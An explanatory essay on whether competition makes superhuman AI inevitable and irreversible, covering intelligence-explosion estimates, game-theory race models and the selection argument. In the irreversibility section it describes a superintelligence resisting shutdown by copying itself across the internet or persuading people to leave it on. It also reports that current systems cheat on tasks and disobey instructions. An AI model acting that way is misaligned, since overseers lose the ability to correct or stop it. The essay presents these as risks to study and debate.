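# Does competition make superhuman AI inevitable and irreversible?

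## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than people drive progress, beyond human prediction and perhaps beyond human control. Many writers who expect it also think nobody can prevent it. They argue that companies have to keep up with their competitors and states with their enemies, so each will build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) it can, whatever its leaders would prefer. Eventually one of them will build a machine that far surpasses people, and the change will be impossible to reverse. Whether this argument is right depends a good deal on what "race", "inevitable" and "irreversible" mean.

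### Superhuman AI and the intelligence explosion

Superhuman AI is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it exceeds people only at arithmetic. Many writers instead use the term "superintelligence" or "artificial superintelligence" (ASI), which Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, define as AI that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all economically relevant domains". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less capable than ASI and matches capable people at most mental work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that ASI may follow soon after AGI and could be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

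The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument for "soon" in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers builds on it in *The Singularity* (2010). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

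Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the idea more measurably, as AI speeding up AI research so much that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. The AI workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 of them on a task that fills a researcher's working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's.

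Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists express this with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, and fades when *r* is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that *r* is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues use these figures. At those values, the first doubling of software quality would take about four and a half months, and each later doubling would take about three quarters as long as the one before. After a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than it is now.

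Three estimates are limited evidence for such a large claim. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may make software research look more productive than it is. Companies could run short of data or of computing power for experiments, or they could encounter tasks that AI cannot do. Some of the work is slow because a single training run can take three months or more.

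In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that AI progress cannot have one unless the time needed to go once round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. For instance, if a capability *A* improves at the rate *A* log *A*, it grows as a double exponential, which is extremely fast but remains finite at any given time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, since something would probably stop the process first. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the word in a sense that requires only that machines surpass people, not that anything becomes infinite.

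*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2025) splits the hypothesis into a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. A reader can accept the first prediction and doubt the second, because the break does not follow automatically from the acceleration. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production.

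As of December 2026, nobody has built superhuman AI, but AI does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic, a leading developer, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that AI carried out 26% of the company's research and development on its own in August 2026, under only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days, and sometimes beat the experts. The systems also disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the productivity gains had not set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

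### Three claims in one sentence

"Competition makes superhuman AI inevitable and irreversible" contains three claims: that competition drives work on superhuman AI, that competition makes superhuman AI certain, and that nobody can reverse the outcome. Any of them can be true while another is false.

Competition can drive work that fails, as when European princes paid rival alchemists to turn lead into gold and none succeeded. Inevitability and irreversibility are also separate properties. A northern lake is certain to freeze every winter, but it thaws every spring. Hunters could have spared the last great auks, flightless seabirds they wiped out in the 1840s, but nobody has been able to bring the species back.

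A writer can accept that competition pushes developers hard without concluding that it makes superhuman AI inevitable or irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes firms and states that value safety but fear falling behind, and so accept risks they would rather avoid. It adds that incentives, liability and coordination can change the outcome.

Competition is a broader idea than a race. In a race, each party speeds up because it fears that another will finish first, so there must be a finish. Countries compete over economic output, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that there is no GDP race. The case for racing to AGI also requires a rival that is racing or likely to start, and whether this holds between the United States and China is disputed. It also requires a large first-mover advantage, meaning a large gain from building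 superhuman AI before rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing is much less frightening if the winner gets no decisive advantage.

"Inevitable" means certain to happen whatever people choose. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is 95% likely has not called it inevitable, mainly because the outcome may still depend on people's choices. An eclipse is inevitable in this sense, but a commuter's trip to work tomorrow is not, even if it is almost certain, because the commuter could stay at home. Similarly, forecasts that companies will keep building more capable AI can be very likely to come true even though the companies could choose to stop. Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each step of his argument for superhuman AI, and his defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*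 that AI is getting closer to the threshold, but holds that crossing it "is not inevitable". The article was written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

A common reply is that someone will eventually build superhuman AI. Suppose the chance that somebody succeeds is one in twenty each year. Over fifty years, the chance comes to about 92%. But if governments could reduce the yearly chance to one in a thousand and keep it there, the fifty-year chance would be about 5%. Anyone who argues that it will happen eventually therefore also needs to show that nobody can keep the yearly chance low.

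### Before superhuman AI and after it

"Irreversible" means impossible to undo afterwards, even if prevention would have been easy. A landslide, for example, may be easy to prevent but impossible to undo. With AI, someone might want to undo either of two things, and judging whether each can be undone requires different evidence.

Irreversibility can refer to the research effort, before superhuman AI exists. Parts of that effort are already permanent. Researchers have published their methods, and several companies have released open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No company can recall the copies. But nobody has to use this knowledge, and governments could still agree on a moratorium, a halt to the development of superhuman AI. If they changed their minds, they could resume development, because the methods would still be available. That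 makes a moratorium easier to agree to but also easier to break.

The other is the result, after superhuman AI exists. The case for calling this result irreversible rests mainly on loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems that matter. Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug. A superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent that, because being switched off would thwart almost any aim it had, and it could copy itself across the internet or talk someone into leaving it on. If so, people could stop it only before it reached superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also distinguish loss of control from ordinary costs because it would be global and irreversible. Superhuman AI that people could still correct and shut down would not be irreversible in this way, and Rendall and colleagues write that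 none of their scenarios "is a foregone conclusion".

The boundary between before and after may also be unclear. Chan and colleagues warn that the opportunity to act may end once an intelligence explosion begins, which could be some time before anyone has a finished superhuman system.

### Two games

People who argue about racing mostly use the language of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both are at the same shop, neither gains by leaving alone for the other one. This is true at either shop, so the game has two equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one the friends will reach.

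Two games recur in the debate. In the opening story of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. With racing in place of confessing, and with each cell giving A's payoff first and B's second, the prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

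| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A races either way, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium.

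The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau, as Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, recounts. Hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can run off after a passing hare. Some writers call it a trust dilemma or a coordination game. These are the payoffs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with holding back in place of hunting the stag:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
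|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A's best choice is to do whatever B does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one results depends on what each party expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, holding back earns A 4*q* on average and racing earns 3 for certain, so A should hold back when *q* is above three quarters. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back earns 3*q* on average and racing earns 1 + 4*q*, which is higher at every value of *q*, so no amount of trust in B makes holding back the better choice.

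But payoffs can change. Suppose an outside authority imposes a 3-point fine on anyone who races alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer's payoff then falls from 5 to 2, holding back becomes the best response to a rival who holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt. So even a true prisoner's dilemma is much stronger support for the claim that competition drives the work than for the claim that the outcome is certain, which would also require that nobody can alter the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a moratorium think racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, while other writers describe the contest as a trust dilemma.

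### Which evidence bears on which claim

The claim of certainty is the easiest of the three to refute and the hardest to prove. It would be false if rivals permanently held back from building superhuman AI. Examples of other races that were run to the finish, however many there were, would only make the claim more probable.

| Kind of evidence | Competition drives the work | The outcome is certain | The outcome is irreversible |
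|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about incentives | Yes | Only if incentives cannot change | No |
| Game models | Yes, for the payoffs they assume | Can count against it, cannot prove it | No, they usually assume it |
| Experiments, war games and surveys | Yes, on a small scale | Weakly | No |
| History of other technologies | Yes | Yes, where rivals held back | Partly, where people gave a technology up |
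| Conduct of AI companies and governments | Yes, most directly | Only up to December 2026 | For the research effort only |
| Research on stopping and controlling AI | No | Yes, if a halt is workable | Yes, most directly |

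## The argument from self-interest and survival

The argument that self-interest will lead somebody to build superhuman AI is decades older than the companies now trying to build it. Most versions start from the premise that a more capable machine makes its owner richer or stronger, so nobody can risk leaving it to a rival. They differ in whose survival is at stake and in how strong their conclusions are.

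### From Good to the Mechanize essay

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant the survival of mankind, not of any company or state. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he thought that only better thinking could save people from nuclear weapons, pollution and war. Good also argued that a machine only as clever as an ordinary person would be a poor investment, since people can produce human brains more easily by having children. But he thought that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. Anyone able to match human intelligence would then have good reason to go beyond it.

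Good had wanted the machine built for the sake of human survival, but he later changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, he suspected that the right word was "extinction" rather than "survival". He wrote that international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. He compared people to lemmings and expected them to build the machine even if it killed them.

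Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would bring about the Singularity if it was possible at all, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine harmless would make it less able than a machine without them, and that human competition would favour the dangerous machine. He called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of people's natural competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, though he thought people could still influence how it began.

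The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not refer to competition. Bostrom noted that it could be false, because a physically possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though research continued. A permanent moratorium on superhuman AI, with other research going on as before, would therefore refute the conjecture. Anyone who uses the conjecture to prove that such a moratorium must fail is assuming the point in dispute.

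Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases the argument on selection instead of motives. Selection operates wherever the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build them differently, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful designs. Companies and armies do much of the selecting. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. The managers find they can just ask for a new campaign, so they stop checking the work closely. Later they give the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted".

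*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that AI that fully replaces workers is inevitable. Its three authors run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The paper also points to economic incentives. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. The conclusion concerns full automation rather than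 superhuman AI, but a machine that could do every job could also do AI research.

*The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, an essay posted to an online forum in 2025, argues that ordinary capitalist and geopolitical competition is enough to make AGI cause human extinction, even if no one is malicious. It predicts that if one company keeps strict safety rules, another will drop them to get ahead, and that if either the United States or China regulates, the other will speed up. Even a worldwide treaty, it argues, would only move the work into classified laboratories.

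### The premises and the two mechanisms

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can build superhuman AI if they keep working at it.
2. Each step towards it gives whoever takes the step an advantage over rivals who do not.
3. Institutions that want to survive will therefore take each step.
4. Institutions that decline will lose money, staff and power to institutions that do not.
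5. Nobody can make every capable institution decline and go on declining.
6. Therefore somebody will build superhuman AI, whatever any one institution chooses.

Premises 3 and 4 describe different mechanisms, and either one alone can keep AI development going. In premise 3, leaders build AI in response to a threat they see. A government could change their minds by removing the threat, or by persuading them that the machine is the greater danger. In premise 4, the leaders' reasons don't matter. Some will build out of greed, vanity or optimism, and their institutions will grow. Persuading a careful company to be more careful then only makes that company smaller. To stop this process, somebody has to change what customers, investors or armies reward.

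A simple calculation shows how displacement would work. Suppose that companies that build hold 10% of an industry's resources and grow by 50% a year, while companies that abstain hold the other 90% and grow by 10%. The builders have half the resources after about seven years and 90% after about fourteen. For two fixed types like these, the Price equation, the general formula for selection that Hendrycks cites, gives the yearly change in the builders' share *p* as

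*p*(1 − *p*)(1.5 − 1.1) / (average growth factor).

At *p* = 0.1 this is about three percentage points. It is zero if the two growth rates are equal, which a tax or a liability rule could bring about. It is also zero if *p* is zero, because selection can only enlarge a group of builders that already exists.

If premises 1 to 4 are all true, they establish that competition drives work on superhuman AI. The conclusion's certainty comes from premise 5, which Vinge and the forum essay assert more than they argue for. Hendrycks doesn't accept that premise. He writes that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and so thwart natural selection. None of the argument's six lines addresses what people could undo afterwards.

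### Whether people can build it, and how quickly

Superhuman AI might be impossible, or it might come so slowly that nobody gains much by being first. Vinge took the first possibility seriously. In 1992, some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed. If they were right, the hardware of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and Vinge thought that hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s. Hardware kept improving after that. *Against the singularity hypothesis* reports that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022.

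Chalmers expects human-level AI first, then AI that surpasses people, then AI that far surpasses them, but only "absent defeaters". These defeaters include disasters and people's own reluctance or resistance. He allows that the first stage could take centuries and the later ones decades. His argument therefore shows only that people will build superhuman AI unless something stops them or they decide not to.

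Thorstad's objections are mainly to the speed. Besides holding that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, *Against the singularity hypothesis* gives four reasons to doubt that AI would improve itself explosively:

- Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, research on semiconductors became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept chips improving only by spending vastly more.
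- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers make nine tenths of a process as fast as they like and can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits intervene. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains.

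Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's reason for expecting the process to continue. Chalmers holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

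These are serious objections to an explosion, but the argument from competition doesn't require one. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. The examples also come from research that people did, and the journal accepted the article in March 2024, before AI did much of the work of building AI. The estimates of *r* above 1 suggest that the research workforce could grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* holds that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that AI systems could still improve themselves enough, in a short time, to matter for safety.

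Slow progress would weaken the rest of the argument more than it weakens premise 1. A company that is six months ahead has an overwhelming lead if capability doubles every month, but a modest one if it doubles every five years. If progress is slow, rivals have less to fear from falling behind, and governments have more time to agree on rules and find out who is breaking them. So a reader who thinks superhuman AI is possible but distant can accept premise 1 but has less reason to accept premises 2 and 5.

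### Whether the wish to survive is a reason to build

An institution that wants to survive has a reason not to build something that may destroy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a hypothetical wartime example in which that reason may not be enough. Military leaders might think that giving AI more control carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, while refraining carries a 99% chance of losing to an enemy. If they see defeat as the end of everything they value, they may accept the 10% risk.

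The reply is sound, but it depends on the 99% figure. If holding back meant a 5% chance of defeat, the same leaders would hold back, even though they feared defeat just as much. The reply also depends on defeat being fatal. A state may believe this of a war, but a company that falls behind usually loses customers and has to cut its spending, and its owners may sell it to the winner. Vinge himself remarked that evolution has left people with an exaggerated idea of how deadly competition is, since in the modern world losers adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. That remark is hard to reconcile with his claim that competitive advantage makes the outcome inevitable.

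Holding back also doesn't remove the danger if a rival goes ahead. Suppose a rival's project alone has a 10% chance of destroying everyone, and a second project would raise the chance to 15%. An institution that starts the second project adds only five percentage points, and it may reasonably accept that risk to avoid defeat. But if the rival would have stopped had the institution held back, starting the project adds all 15 points. The wish to survive therefore supports building mainly when an institution's leaders already expect others to build. Premise 3 depends on premise 5 here, so it can't be used to support premise 5.

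Leaders also disagree about the size of the danger. Ten companies may see the same evidence but estimate the danger differently, and the company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead. This defends the argument better than any appeal to a survival instinct, because it explains how somebody might build a dangerous machine even if most people judge the danger correctly.

### Whether institutions behave as if they had an instinct

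Companies and states are made up of people with different interests. A founder may want fame more than the company's survival, while an engineer can get another job if the company fails. A government has ministries that compete with one another and voters who can replace it. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago gives examples from AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret would probably have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Drago also writes that most people inside OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed.

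Hendrycks answers that selection produces behaviour that looks self-interested without anyone intending it. A lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't understand genetics, and the liver fluke that drives an ant up a blade of grass to be eaten has no plan. Similarly, divided and muddled companies could still behave, as a group, as if they had an instinct to build, because companies that didn't build would have gone out of business.

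Selection among institutions requires many institutions and many rounds of competition, and frontier AI has few of either. States rarely disappear because they lack a technology. Competition often eliminates a product rather than the institution that makes it, as in Hendrycks's own example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had a near-monopoly, yet users abandoned it for better browsers, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. The company survived and replaced it with a browser based on the same technology as its rival, Google Chrome. Institutions under pressure can imitate the winner instead of dying, so displacement often means that they change what they do, and they can change again if the pressure changes.

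Selection also fails to penalise mistakes that destroy everyone. If careless companies suffered regular small disasters, customers and insurers would learn to avoid them and careful companies would gain. But a disaster that destroys everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. This supports premise 4, because competition could reward carelessness until the disaster happened. Hendrycks thinks something like this has already begun. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Its successors learn for themselves, and they are far more capable and far harder to understand. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is harder to say how much competition contributed, since a developer with no rivals would also have wanted the better program.

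### Reasons to build without a rival

People have reasons besides rivalry to build superhuman AI. A company with no competitors would still profit from a machine that could do any job. I. J. Good wanted the machine to solve mankind's problems, and Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives. Many researchers work on AI out of curiosity.

Some influential people want machines to succeed humanity. Hendrycks repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's account of an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has written that people will not remain the crown of creation, and that this is all right. Hendrycks finds these views alarming and replies on their own terms that slowing down would, at worst, lose a future civilisation a few galaxies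 a year, which is trivial compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by hurrying.

If motives such as curiosity or a belief in machine successors are enough by themselves, people would keep working on superhuman AI after the race ended. That makes superhuman AI more likely, but it weakens the claim that competition is the cause. Competition probably matters most for the pace of the work and the amount of money behind it. A curious researcher can't pay for a large data centre, and an investor who feared no rival could wait a few years for a safer design. An agreement between rivals would not stop people who want machines to succeed us, so somebody would also have to deny them the means to continue.

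### "If we do not, someone else will"

Engineers, companies and governments all say "If we don't build it, someone else will," and whether this is true depends on who "we" are. If one engineer resigns, the company can usually hire another. If a whole company stops, its rivals may take its customers, but its staff and equipment would take time to move. If a large country stops, perhaps one or two others could take its place. If every capable country stops, nobody is left to build it. The claim becomes less plausible as "we" gets larger, so the fact that it is true for one engineer is no evidence that it is true for everyone together.

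The examples of paired inventors in the Mechanize essay have the same limitation. Héroult had the process for making cheap aluminium too, so Hall was not necessary, but that doesn't show what would have happened if both men had been under the same prohibition. The examples also come from a biased sample, because things that everyone declined to invent left no patent disputes.

Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have done without some technologies, notably human cloning, but argue that only a quick and overwhelming advantage makes a technology impossible to resist. Drago objects that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, since defenders can say that any technology people never develop wasn't important enough. The objection succeeds if defenders judge the advantage after the event, but not if they say beforehand which technologies offer such an advantage and then check whether anyone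 gave one of them up.

Even when someone else would do the work, they may take longer or do it differently. Drago reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. A company doesn't pay that much for someone it can easily replace. Few people can advance the field, so a few dozen refusals might delay progress, though that is far short of halting it.

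Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil had the best-known dispute about giving up dangerous research. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but that small groups might one day misuse these newer technologies with little more than knowledge. The products could also copy themselves. Joy proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons as a precedent, and called for verification and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse such work.

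Kurzweil, an inventor whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, replied in essays and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that dangerous technologies result from thousands of small steps, nearly all of them harmless and useful. To prevent the last step, a government would have to forbid most of the earlier ones, which would take a totalitarian state and deprive sick people of cures. The least responsible people would also continue the research underground, and everyone else would lack the knowledge to defend themselves. Kurzweil did accept narrow prohibitions, for instance on machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy agreed enough on this to write a joint article in the *New York Times* in October 2005 against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

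Joy's and Kurzweil's cases are each weaker on one point when applied to superhuman AI. Joy's proposal is least workable for the technologies he feared most, because if small groups can do the work in secret, inspectors have too many places to look. Kurzweil's prediction that the work would go underground assumes that it could be hidden. The forum essay on competitive engines, which argues that AGI is unstoppable, concedes that developing it currently takes enormous resources, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Kurzweil's point about small steps is harder to answer. Companies improve AI by making useful products slightly better, and a law against superhuman AI would have to specify at which improvement they must stop.

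Simple arithmetic makes the sentence look stronger than it is. Suppose that each of *n* institutions able to build superhuman AI independently abstains with probability 0.95. The probability that all of them abstain is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.86 for three institutions and 0.36 for twenty. With twenty, at least one probably builds it, even though each is very likely to abstain. For all twenty to abstain with probability 0.9, each would have to abstain with probability 0.995.

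The independence is doing much of the work, however. If all that anyone knows is that each institution abstains with probability 0.95, the chance that they all do so can lie anywhere in a range:

| Institutions able to build | All abstain, if they decide independently | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.95 |

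The highest figure applies if the institutions always make the same choice. The lowest applies if no two ever build on the same occasion, because then their 5% chances of building add up. With three institutions, the range is narrow and restraint is likely in any case. With twenty, the chance of restraint depends almost entirely on how the choices are connected.

An agreement can link the institutions' choices. For example, twenty institutions might have a 90% chance of signing an enforceable treaty, under which each abstains with probability 0.995, and a 10% chance of failing to agree, after which each abstains with probability 0.545. Any one institution still abstains with probability 0.95 overall, but the chance that all twenty abstain is now about 0.81, more than twice the figure for independent choices. A frightening accident that everyone witnessed, or a sole supplier of essential chips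 refusing to sell, could have a similar effect. Independence is a better assumption when each institution judges the danger privately, from its own evidence and with its own mistakes.

Imitation alone doesn't lower the chance that everyone abstains, because the others follow only after one institution has started building. But it means a single failure produces twenty builders instead of one. An institution that expects this might start first to avoid being left behind, which would lower the 0.95 chance that each institution abstains.

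Both numbers can also change with time. If 0.95 is the probability of abstaining for one year, the probability that three independent institutions all abstain for ten years is only 0.21. *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction* predicts that cheaper computing and more widespread expertise will eventually let independent groups build AGI. In that case *n* would rise from a handful to hundreds, and no realistic level of individual restraint would be enough. This is the best argument for premise 5. It assumes that computing will become cheap enough and that nobody will control who gets it, but governments can restrict access.

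### Belief in inevitability

James O'Sullivan suggested in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that belief in inevitability may help bring about superhuman AI. Investors put money into what they think is coming. Officials who believe a halt is impossible don't spend years negotiating one. Rivals who think everyone else will race have more reason to race themselves. In the stag hunt described earlier, holding back was the better choice only if a side thought the other was more than 75% likely to hold back too, so a rumour that lowered that estimate from 80% to 70% would be enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

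The belief that automation is inevitable also helps with recruiting. Drago points out that the Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and compares its writers to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to start one. He argues that people who really think an outcome is inevitable have no need to work for it. This isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues hold that people can still choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and someone who is certain of an outcome may still want it sooner. But if hiring engineers hastens automation, then declining to work on it delays it, so at least the timing is open to choice. The essay argues separately that full automation is desirable. A reader could accept that it is inevitable but think it harmful, and so want it to come as late as possible.

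Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects more broadly that the essay leaves out the possibility that humanity's ability to act together could change. He grants that people are not very well coordinated now, but he thinks the long-term trend is towards acting more deliberately, and that a civilisation that did so could choose among technologies. The trend is debatable, and even if it is real, coordination may not come in time. His objection is still a fair reply to anyone who treats the present level of coordination as fixed.

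It is uncertain how much the belief that superhuman AI is inevitable affects what people do, and it could affect different people in different ways. Good's comparison with lemmings might make one official give up and another demand a ban. If superhuman AI would arrive partly because people expect it, it is not inevitable, since their expectations can change. But expecting a halt to succeed would not be enough to make it succeed. A government that wants to hold back still has to judge what its rivals will do and what it could lose if it is wrong.

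## Game models of whether to race or hold back

The simplest models of an AI race have two parties, and each decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. In the three main ones, from 2025 and 2026, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for some payoffs and closer to a stag hunt for others. The boundary between the two games differs across the models, mainly because their assumptions differ about what happens when both sides hold back.

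### What speed gains and what it costs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries developing AGI. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff *B*, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

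Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries keep to the baseline, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus *c*, and its slower rival 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, minus *c*. If both accelerate, each gets 60 minus *c*. With a shared cost of 10, the payoffs are these, with the first country's given first:

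| *c* = 10 | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First country: baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **First country: accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since 66 is more than 60 and 50 is more than 34. Both countries accelerate and get 50, when they could have had 60. With a shared cost of 30, the payoffs change:

| *c* = 30 | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerates |
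|---|---|---|
| **First country: baseline** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **First country: accelerates** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

Each country now does best to match its rival, holding back if the rival holds back (60 against 46) and racing if the rival races (30 against 14). The game has become a stag hunt, with two equilibria.

The change comes at *c* = 16. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second, so the gain from speed is

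(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 0.2 × 80 = 16.

Accelerating is the dominant choice when this gain is larger than *c*. The gain falls to 8 if speed helps only half as much (*x* = 0.4) or if the loser gets 60 instead of 20. So a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI could turn the first game into the second without making AGI any more dangerous.

However, both countries have to see the cost as higher than the gain. If one government puts *c* at 30 and the other puts it at 10, the second will accelerate whatever the first does, and the first government's best reply is to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share a view of the risks, and stress that cooperation would need ways for each to check what the other is doing.

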